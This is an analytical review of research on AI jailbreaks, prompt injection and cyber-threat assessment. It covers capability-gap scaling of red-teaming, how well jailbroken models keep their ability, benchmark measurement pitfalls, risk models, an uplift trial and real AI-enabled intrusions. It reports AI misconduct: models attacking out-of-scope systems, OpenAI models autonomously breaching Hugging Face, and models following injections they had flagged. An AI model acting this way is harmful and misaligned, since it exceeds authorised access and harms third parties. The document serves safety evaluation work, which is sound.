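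*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also found that models that scored better on their ordinary task followed injected instructions more often. This evidence is weaker because the study compared GPT-3.5 Turbo, on which both kinds of attack succeeded every time, with models fine-tuned to resist injection. The difference in training could explain the result.

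### The capability gap

The most detailed evidence for the second view comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, May 2025, revised February 2026). The researchers had 22 AI models write jailbreaks against 29 target models, covering more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair, the researchers kept the best result from four attack methods. They also removed the attackers' refusal training so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of skill.

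They scored capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the logit of the attack success rate to the gap. The median line is

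logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

Converted back to percentages, this is an S-shaped curve. The strongest attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro, and the line gives these success rates for it:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 85% | 5% |

The researchers also plotted the highest success rate any attacker achieved against each target. This rate declined slowly until the target's score reached that of the strongest attacker, then fell quickly. An S-shaped curve explained 83% of the variation, but only after they excluded four of the 29 targets. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family also closely matched results for advanced closed models that they hadn't used to fit it.

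The four excluded targets were early Llama models from Meta, which were much harder to jailbreak than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted. Llama 2 70B, for example, scored only about 33%. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that safety training made these models exceptions. The Llama 2 models tended to refuse even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B's training seems to have included attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

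These exceptions show that a weak model can resist a strong attacker, so capability isn't the only factor in attack success. They also raise a doubt about the trend itself, because developers have improved capability and safety training over the same years and the study can't fully separate their effects. The researchers wanted to measure the computing power used for safety training, but developers rarely disclose it.

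The curve probably reflects compliance more than comprehension, because the attackers mostly wrote in ordinary language, which even weak targets could usually follow. Panfilov and colleagues report that Huang, Li and Tang (2025) saw both effects in a different setting. Highly capable models refused more consistently, while weak ones often failed to produce anything harmful because they couldn't.

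Panfilov and colleagues use the median line to forecast that human attackers will become less effective. They assume that a human would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, which gives a success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 95%. But they acknowledge that people learn from one attack to the next, and a better attack method shifts the curve. The predicted decline seems reasonable, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

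### Whether one benchmark is enough

Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that MMLU-Pro is an imperfect measure of an attacker's ability. Attack success correlated most strongly with scores in the social sciences, including psychology, and less strongly with those in science and mathematics. The researchers speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion and insight into how others think. This is only a correlation, and the most capable models did well in nearly every subject. Still, if attack success depends on persuasion, a model trained to be persuasive could become a better attacker without scoring higher on MMLU-Pro.

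The target needs different abilities from the attacker. It has to recognize a harmful request and refuse it, and MMLU-Pro tests neither ability. Subtracting one model's MMLU-Pro score from the other's treats attack and defense as the same skill.

The scores may not be fully comparable either. The researchers tested the open models without letting them reason step by step, but took the closed models' scores from published results, where the models probably could. If so, the study overstates the gap for the closed models it used to check the curve.

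Other measures of capability haven't predicted resistance to prompt injection well. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was −0.31. Higher-scoring models tended to be slightly more resistant, but the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in success rates, and with only 13 models a correlation this weak could easily be chance (p = 0.3). All 13 models were also fairly capable, which makes any effect of capability harder to see than in a study that includes very weak models.

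Even among one developer's models, capability doesn't reliably predict which are more vulnerable to attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 fits the second view, but the result for GPT-5-Nano doesn't. Either its training made it more resistant, or it was less able to do what the attackers wanted.

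### How much ability a jailbreak costs

A jailbroken model often gives worse answers than it would to a plain request, especially if the jailbreak is complicated. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a study done at Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this loss. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks of scientific knowledge and reasoning. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best score, as an attacker might.

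| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal → jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal → jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| Average share of score lost | 33.1% | 7.7% |

The Opus 4.6 figures are for its maximum reasoning effort. Without it, the average loss works out to about 11%. Most of the 7.7% comes from CloningScenarios, and the average loss on the other four benchmarks is about 3.5%.

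Because the questions were harmless, the models had little reason to refuse, so the loss mainly reflects the other two factors, comprehension and competence. Comprehension seems to explain much of the difference between the models. In transcripts from three of them, success at decoding the cipher correlated strongly with answering correctly (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

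Jailbreaks cost stronger models more performance on questions that require reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mainly tests recall. Five benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern, but a preliminary experiment fits it. A version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average on long biology tasks that involved using tools and directing other agents, compared with 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice questions. The loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak, and the researchers warn that an attacker could adapt jailbreaks to such tasks better than they did.

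These results weaken the argument that even if attackers sometimes jailbreak a model, the jailbroken version won't be good enough to be dangerous. Suppose a model scores 92% on a test and experts think that 75% is enough to help with a serious attack. If jailbreaking the model cut its score by 33.1%, it would score about 62%, but if the cut were 7.7%, it would still score about 85%. The argument could therefore hold for one model but fail for its successor, even if the jailbreaks hadn't changed.

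The average drop in scores is also the wrong figure to rely on, because attackers can choose the jailbreak. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues consider the strongest, got past Anthropic's filters on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts and lowered the three protected models' scores by less than 5%. Even a large drop may do little to limit attackers if the model starts out strong enough. Jailbroken Opus 4.6, at maximum effort, beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks.

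Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models not count on jailbreaks meaningfully reducing a model's ability. That seems right as a default, though a developer could argue for a loss on a specific task if it had tested that task with the best available jailbreaks. The study covers only Claude models, and most of its jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters. Zhu and colleagues also assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

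The study also left out jailbreaks written by another AI model, the kind Panfilov and colleagues used. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Nikolić and others in which two of the same four attack methods reduced older models' performance by more than 90%. Some of the successful attacks in the capability-gap study may therefore have produced harmful content that was of little use to an attacker. Nobody seems to have checked whether this performance loss also shrinks in stronger models.

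### Robustness through incompetence

A model can also look safe because it can't finish what an attacker wants. In *WASP*, a test of agents that use websites, by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), prompt injections at least partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete the attacker's goal, which the researchers call "security by incompetence". According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), WASP counts all cases in which the agent turns to the injected task and, separately, those in which it finishes the task.

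Suppose injections divert an agent 80% of the time, and it completes 10% of the injected tasks it starts, so the attack success rate is 8%. If an upgrade lets the agent complete 60% of those tasks and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 48%. The agent is no easier to divert than before, but someone who had seen only the attack success rate would probably think the upgrade had weakened its defenses.

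Benchmarks that count only completed goals hide this problem. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses one such benchmark, AgentDojo, in which agents handle simulated banking, travel and office tasks. If an attacker tells an agent to send money and it sends the money to the wrong account, AgentDojo records a failed attack even though the user has lost the money. A second test in the study, DirectInject, counts an attack as successful as soon as the agent calls the tool the attacker chose, so it comes closer to measuring whether the agent obeyed.

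An attack can disrupt the user's work even if it misses its goal. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 8.4% of the time, but the model's score on the user's own tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on web pages containing injections. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when given a page as plain text, 1.1% when given the HTML, and 0.2% when given the raw server response. The researchers warn against interpreting the lower rates as resistance, because in many cases the model failed to produce a usable answer. A more capable model might process the HTML successfully and then follow the injection.

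However, incompetence doesn't reliably protect weak models from injections. In the same study, small models followed 4.2% of injections overall, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% each for medium-sized and closed models. Some models recognized an injection and warned the user about it, but still followed it.

Plain harmful requests require little comprehension, so small models are especially exposed to them. Wang and colleagues found that 37.3% of the 59 small models they tested gave harmful answers to more than half of such requests without a jailbreak. Under jailbreaks, 61.0% of the models had an average attack success rate above 40%. Vulnerability depended more on how developers trained the models than on model size. Some of the weakest models repeated the same harmful sentences, which counts as harmful but is unlikely to help anyone.

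GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, is highly capable and resists prompt injection well. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in internal tests, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of what it was. Astra is much better than earlier models at long tasks, so its resistance is unlikely to come from an inability to carry out the injected instructions. OpenAI credits adversarial training, in which an automated attacker repeatedly tries to mislead the model and the model learns to resist.

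The internal tests may have favored Astra because they came from the same automated attack program that OpenAI used for training. The outside evidence also shows a gain, but a smaller one. On 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from its competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but Astra's capability and its training improved together. Measuring how much each contributed would require a comparison with an equally capable model that did not have the training.

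### Why success rates are hard to compare

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an audit from October 2026, shows why collecting success rates from many papers and plotting them against capability could easily mislead. It applied eight attacks to three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests each time.

The choice of judge made the largest difference to the measured success rate. For an attack that translates requests into languages with little text online, a check for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), ranking it first of the eight attacks. An AI judge using the StrongREJECT scoring guide counted only four (2.7%), ranking it last. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

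The number of attempts matters too. On Vicuna, one attack had a success rate of 64% and another 32%. When both were limited to five candidate answers per request, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The first attack's method of searching for prompts had also changed, so the limit alone may not explain the reversal.

In another experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without any jailbreak. The phrase check found at least one success for every request, while the AI judge found at least one for half of them. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

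As in capability tests, repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. The next table shows what different studies would report if each attempt on a model had an independent 1% chance of success.

| What the study counts | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Each attempt separately, as Dziemian and colleagues do | 1% |
| At least one success in 15 attempts, as in Gray Swan's test of Astra | 14% |
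| At least one success in 25 attempts, as Panfilov and colleagues do | 22% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts, as in the audit's repeated requests | 63% |

A single dataset can give very different attack success rates, depending on whether successes are divided by attempts or by submissions. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

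The audit didn't repeat the whole experiment or check the AI judge against independent human labels, so its figures may not be accurate. But the differences it found are so large that a paper's success rate means little unless the paper also states the judge, the definition of success and the number of attempts. The audit recommends reporting how success changes with the number of attempts, and giving unmodified requests the same number of attempts as the attack.

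### Predicting susceptibility from behavior

Since general capability is an unreliable guide, evaluators could instead predict a model's susceptibility from how it answers a small set of prompts. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried this with models from 24 providers. They converted each model's answers into lists of numbers, so that models with similar answers were close together, and estimated a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its nearest neighbors.

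The full evaluation used 2,622 prompts. A method that combined the neighbors' rates with the new model's own results on only 50 prompts was good at identifying the most susceptible quarter of models. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would get about 0.25. The neighbors' rates alone scored 0.87. With 50 prompts, the combined method gave 84% of the weight to the new model's own results, so its success was largely due to testing the model directly. The neighbors' rates were most useful when the researchers had only a few prompts.

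Even harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so an evaluator could get a rough estimate for a first screening without asking a model for anything dangerous.

The researchers' combined method needed as few as five prompts to beat a simple guess, the average success rate of other models from the same provider. They didn't test whether a capability score would have done as well, so the study doesn't directly show that behavior is a better predictor than capability. However, two models with the same capability label can behave very differently under attack, and a method based on their answers can detect that difference.

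The predictions cover one fixed set of attacks. A new kind of attack could change which models are most susceptible, especially if it requires comprehension that only some models have. A developer could also train a model to refuse these particular prompts without making it safer against others. Helm and colleagues' method is therefore best suited to deciding which models to test fully first.

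## How a capability level enters a threat assessment

To judge a threat from a capability level, an analyst also needs to know who would use the model, whether they can get access to it, what they would attack, how well the target is defended and how much damage a successful attack would do. Jailbreaks matter because they widen access.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, express the risk from one kind of attack as a product:

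expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected annual loss is $100 million. A new model then doubles the success rate of each group that uses it and lets that group attempt five times as many attacks. The loss rises to $1 billion if all 200 groups can use the model but to $190 million if only 20 can, even though the model's capability level is the same in both cases.

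### Requirement sets

Irregular connects capability levels to threats through requirement sets. An attacker can usually carry out the attack described in a threat model in several ways, each needing a different combination of abilities. For each way, analysts write a requirement set, which lists the minimum level of each ability needed. An AI model poses the threat if it meets every minimum in at least one set.

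Irregular's example is a fully autonomous agent that attacks large corporate networks. A model that can only write targeted phishing emails is irrelevant to that threat. Adding even basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving through a network greatly changes the risk.

Suppose a model working alone tries to steal a company's customer records. It could trick an employee into giving up a password, then move through the network from that person's laptop to the database. It could also break into a public server that is already connected to the database, which requires a better exploit but less movement through the network.

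| Ability | Phishing route needs | Exploit route needs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing deceptive emails | Practitioner | – | Practitioner | Non-expert |
| Writing exploits | – | Expert | Apprentice | Expert |
| Moving through a network | Practitioner | Apprentice | Apprentice | Apprentice |
| Avoiding detection | Apprentice | Apprentice | Apprentice | Apprentice |

Model B poses the threat through the exploit route. Model A doesn't pose it, and still wouldn't if its exploit skills improved to practitioner level. If its ability to move through networks improved by one level, however, it would pose the threat through the phishing route. An overall label for "cybersecurity" would hide this difference.

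The sets also depend on the attacker and the target. If a person handles the movement through the network, Model A can already do everything else the phishing route requires. If the company makes its staff log in with physical security keys, the phishing route as described no longer works, because a stolen password is not enough to log in.

One weakness of the method is that it gives only a yes or a no, while quantitative methods keep the probabilities. If "meets the minimum" means a 10% success rate, a model that just meets three minimums would complete all three steps in about one of every thousand attempts, assuming the steps are independent and each attempt allows one try per step.

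### A Bayesian network

A January 2026 paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, proposes using Bayesian networks to set thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain variables, with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it. Analysts break a threshold into measurable variables, draw the arrows, and give each variable probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. They take these probabilities from model evaluations, incident data and expert opinion. When new evidence changes one variable, the network recalculates the rest.

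The paper sketches a network for phishing but doesn't calculate a result from it. A much smaller version shows how the arithmetic works. The paper cites an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Suppose that AI writes 10% of all phishing emails, and that spam filters let through 20% of those and 10% of the others. The chance that a phishing email leads to a click is then

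0.1 × 0.2 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.0216

or about 2.2%. If AI wrote half of all phishing emails, the figure would be 6.0%. If the filters then became as good at stopping AI-written emails as other ones, it would fall to 3.3%.

Analysts can also use the network to infer the probable cause of a click. In the first case, half of all clicks come from AI-written emails, although these make up only a tenth of all emails. In the second case, 90% of clicks do.

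Only the two click rates in this example come from measurements. The share of emails written by AI and the filter rates are invented, and a real analyst might not have much better data. The Berkeley paper warns that data on AI-enabled attacks is often unavailable and that security companies may overstate threats such as phishing in their reports to increase demand for their products. Someone also has to review the diagram regularly, since attackers may find a route it leaves out.

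Murray and colleagues had already built larger networks for nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They proceeded as follows:

1. They estimated the four factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review.
2. They divided each attack into steps, based on a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. They assumed that every included step must succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities.
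3. They described an AI model by the hardest task it could complete on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report flaws.
4. They asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could complete a given task, and how uncertain they were.
5. They repeatedly drew values at random from the experts' ranges to get a distribution for the total loss.

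The benchmark scores are measured, and the estimates for a world without AI rest partly on data, but the link between a score and its effect on real attacks rests entirely on judgment. Supplying those judgments takes a lot of work. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts each gave 50 estimates and then revised them. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts.

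Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so it shows how much the choice of judges matters. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities, and one expert estimated that a factor would be a third as high with AI as without it.

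The networks' estimates showed increased risk from the best AI of autumn 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right. Their results also suggest that better capability tests would remove only part of the uncertainty, because such tests mainly help to estimate the chance of success, on which the experts already largely agreed. They help much less in estimating how many people will attack or how much damage the attacks will do.

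### From range results to expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product to propose minimum thresholds that every developer would share and outsiders could check. They reject Cybench as a measure because the best models now solve about 93% of it. Instead they use The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, which Claude Mythos Preview took over in six of ten attempts.

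The calculation for ransomware attacks on large companies starts from 50,000 attacks a year without AI and adds an assumed 10%, or 5,000 attacks, for AI. With the 60% success rate from the range and an assumed loss of $4 million per success, the added attacks cause $12 billion in losses a year. The total for ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year for a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview.

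| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | $500 billion | Outside estimate, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Number, success rate and cost of attacks without AI, for each kind | Varies | Judged, and adjusted to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attacks due to AI | 2% to 20% | Judged |
| Success rate of extra ransomware and data-theft attacks on large companies | 60% | Measured on the range |
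| Success rate of other extra attacks | 0.1% to 30% | Judged |
| Effect of access, relative to public access | From nearly 0 for internal use to 2 for open weights | Judged |

The next table shows how the result changes with one input at a time.

| Change | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Success rate on the range is 20% | $55.9 billion |
| Success rate on the range is zero | $49.9 billion |
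| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| Defenders' own AI prevents three quarters of the harm from less skilled attackers | $30.7 billion |
| Developer releases the model's weights | $135.8 billion |
| Developer adds safety filters to public access | $39.3 billion |
| Developer admits only vetted users | $0.32 billion |

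The range result is the only direct measurement of the model, and setting it to zero lowers the total by about a quarter. Moving from open weights to vetted access lowers the total by a factor of more than 400, but that factor comes from the researchers' judgment. They describe the access figures as targets for an audit to check. On their central estimate, the harm would fall below $1 billion a year only if safeguards reduced exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

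Even the measured input, the 60% result from the range, may not be the probability the calculation needs. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of taking over a large company's network by multiplying the chances of the individual steps, which they took from Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario. This gave 8.4%, about a seventh of the range result, and they leave the discrepancy as an open question. The range gives the model a foothold in the network, which explains part of the discrepancy, but leaving out the step of getting in raises the product only to about 14%. The range also has no active defenders, and the steps from the ransomware scenario describe a somewhat different attack. Using 8.4% instead of 60% would reduce the estimated total harm to about $52 billion.

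The calculation covers only the extra attacks. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attacks on large companies from the assumed 50% to 60%, the increase would add another $20 billion.

Under the lowest proposed threshold, a model would trigger stronger safeguards once its rate of complete takeovers on The Last Ones was distinguishable from zero, with a fixed harness and a budget of 100 million tokens. Anterola and colleagues chose this threshold because no model before 2026 had completed the range. Their harm estimate couldn't have justified it, since it assigns almost $50 billion in harm even to a model that never completes the range. They also propose higher thresholds for autonomously finding flaws and for autonomously breaking into hardened targets.

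The rule for "distinguishable from zero" needs to be changed. The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval it specifies, a single success is always enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of meeting the threshold in ten attempts, so two evaluators could easily disagree about it. If the lower end had to exceed 2%, a model would need two successes in ten attempts.

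### Who the attacker is

These calculations group attackers into broad classes, but attackers in the same class can need very different things from a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. Its examples include a radicalized microbiologist and a small group of criminal hackers.

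| Attribute | Microbiologist | Criminal hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Can run their own model | Can build tools around a model |
| Knowledge of the field | Some specific expertise | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organization | Works alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | Shared university laboratory | Dedicated equipment |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
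| Time | One to six months | One day to one week |

Someone might call both the microbiologist and the hackers "moderately capable", but a model would help them in different ways. The microbiologist already knows the science, so a model that answers textbook questions adds little, while one that can plan a project might add a great deal. The hackers don't know enough about their targets, so a model that answers factual questions could be very useful to them. A test of factual knowledge is therefore more relevant to the hackers, and a test of planning is more relevant to the microbiologist.

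An attacker's budget can matter just as much. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack per attempt, each attempt costs $85, the attempts are independent, and the target doesn't react. Someone with $1,000 can afford 11 attempts and has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. A group with $50,000 can afford 588 and is almost certain to succeed. Zhang asks whether evaluators should report success within five attempts or within 100. For this model the figures are 23% and 99%, and which is relevant depends on the attacker.

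Zhang reviewed twelve developers' safety policies, and four of them don't describe the attacker for either cyber or weapons of mass destruction. The AI company Magic describes the cyber attacker in unusual detail, as a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing.

Defined tiers still leave some ambiguity. Zhang describes the microbiologist as having little experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots, yet assigns a tier meant for people who run their own models. If Zhang, who wrote the taxonomy, can choose a questionable tier, evaluators at different companies probably will too. Defined tiers do let readers see the choice and dispute it.

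### Uplift and autonomy

Measuring uplift requires human participants, whereas autonomous capability is what a model achieves without human help. A model that can't complete a whole task on its own can still provide a lot of uplift.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled trial of uplift in hacking. The researchers paired 40 participants, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses). One randomly chosen person in each pair could use Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could use no language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a company network. Experts checked the weaknesses participants reported and gave each confirmed one a severity score from one to eight. The researchers also ran the model once by itself.

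| | People with the model | People without it | Model alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Got findings inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The uplift was large, and the model cost only about $7.50 per participant, roughly 5% of what participants were paid. But the model didn't help with everything. The highest score, 158, came from someone without it, and two people without it entered the internal network through a gateway that nobody with the model managed to exploit.

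Participants helped mainly by deciding where the model should spend its time. The model working alone kept attacking one web application and never got further. One participant saw it stall on the same application and sent it to a different one, from which it reached the internal network. After the model reported that it had run out of options, a second participant made it continue, and it got in. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

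The model's score of 76 would have been a poor measure of the threat. Working alone, the model outscored the average person who had its help, but all its findings were on the outer part of the network. It would have failed a test that covered only autonomous entry to the internal network, although people using the model got in more than four times as often as people without it. That failure is also weak evidence that the model can't get in alone, because it comes from a single run.

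The trial covers one network and one fairly accessible model. Its average gain may not apply to complete beginners, so a threshold about beginners needs a trial with them. Zhang describes such a trial in biology, in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate as novices with only internet search. But those novices did knowledge tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues' participants had to carry out an attack.

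Uplift and autonomy also affect the expected loss differently. A model that needs a person to direct it can make each attacker more successful and bring in new attackers, but the number of attacks still depends on how many people are available. With a fully autonomous model, the limit on the number of attacks is how much computing power an attacker can pay for. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate, which adds a percentage to the existing number of attacks, could be too low for such a model.

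### Two real intrusions

Capability levels derived from tests can be checked against real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI in an espionage campaign against government agencies, technology companies and other targets. According to the Berkeley paper, the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, moving through networks and taking data.

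No model at the time had completed The Last Ones, so none would have met Anterola and colleagues' lowest threshold. Yet at least one was already carrying out most of a serious attack. People probably did the rest. A threshold based on complete autonomy can miss a model that is dangerous when skilled people use it.

The campaign can't show how much the AI added, because a state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organizations without it, only more slowly. The AI's share of the work is also a poor measure of its importance, since the 10% to 20% that people did may have included the decisions the attack depended on. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many other attempts failed.

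The Berkeley paper suggests testing a Bayesian network by giving it the data available before such a campaign and checking whether it predicts the campaign. This would be a useful test, but analysts would have to build the network without knowing what happened. Otherwise, they could include the path the campaign took.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence of autonomy, since nobody had asked OpenAI's models to attack the company. It shows that the models could attack a real organization that hadn't prepared its systems as a test, but not how often such an attempt would succeed or whether the models could have defeated stronger defenses. The incident is also poor evidence of how much damage a criminal could do with the same capability, because the models were only looking for help with a test.

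Assessments that begin with a human attacker leave out attacks that the model starts itself. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model only its developer can use adds less than $10 million a year in harm. Their estimate covers misuse by employees, a compromise of the developer's systems and theft of the model, but not the model attacking someone on its own initiative. An assessment of a model still in development needs to include that possibility.

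## What a wrong label does to a threat assessment

If a developer places a model in too low a level, the model has weaker safeguards than it needs, and the resulting attacks harm other people. Placing it in too high a level subjects defenders and ordinary users to refusals and delays from safeguards that prevent little harm. Both errors also hurt the developer, but most of the harm falls on others, so a developer that considers only its own losses can easily misjudge how to weigh one error against the other.

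### When safeguards are worth their cost

Suppose attackers use a model in 200 attacks a year, and each successful attack costs the victim $5 million. If the model is below a certain capability level, 2% of the attacks succeed and the yearly loss is $20 million. If it is at that level, 10% succeed and the loss is $100 million. Safeguards cost $15 million a year, including the cost to legitimate users, and prevent 80% of the additional $80 million loss, or $64 million.

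| Yearly cost of attacks and safeguards | Model is below the level | Model is at the level |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | $20 million | $100 million |
| With safeguards | $35 million | $51 million |

Leaving the safeguards off a model that is at the level costs an extra $49 million, and applying them to a model that is below it costs an extra $15 million. If p is the probability that the model is at the level, applying the safeguards has the lower expected cost when 49p is greater than 15(1 − p), or when p is above about 23%. The developer should therefore sometimes apply them even if it thinks the model is probably below the level.

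Now suppose the developer starts with a probability of 30% and tests the model. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly places 5% of weaker models at the level. If it catches a share s of the models that really are at the level, the probability that a model is at the level despite a "below" result is

0.3(1 − s) / (0.3(1 − s) + 0.7 × 0.95)

| Share of at-level models the test catches | Probability left after a "below" result | Expected yearly saving from safeguards | Worth $15 million? |
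|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | $7.6 million | No |
| 30% | 24% | $15.4 million | Yes |
| 10% | 29% | $18.5 million | Yes |

A tight token limit or a basic harness could easily cut the share of at-level models that a test catches from 70% to 30%. In this example, a "below" result justifies leaving the safeguards off only if the test catches at least 32% of at-level models. At 30%, the developer would see the same "below" result but should turn the safeguards on.

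With a test that catches 30%, the wrong decision costs about $0.4 million a year on average. That average combines a 76% chance of saving $15 million with a 24% chance of losing $49 million, and the savings and losses fall mostly on different people.

### A level that may have been too low

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 may be a real example of a wrong label. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the two models responsible were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as more capable. The intrusion happened during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI had rated Sol only High, a level that doesn't require safeguards during development.

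The harm to the victim is fairly clear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace the credentials and bring in outside investigators.

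Sol's level was less clearly wrong. The stronger model may have done the hardest parts, and breaking into one company doesn't establish that a model can defeat hardened targets in general. Epoch AI concluded that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack, so the tests hadn't missed the capability. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the evaluation and, according to Axios, believes they would have prevented the intrusion. If High was the right level for Sol, the framework required too little protection for High models in development.

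### Defensive work that safeguards blocked

Safeguards hinder some legitimate users even when a model's level is right, so a blocked request is not evidence that the level is too high. Blocked requests do help to measure how much an unnecessarily high level would hinder legitimate users.

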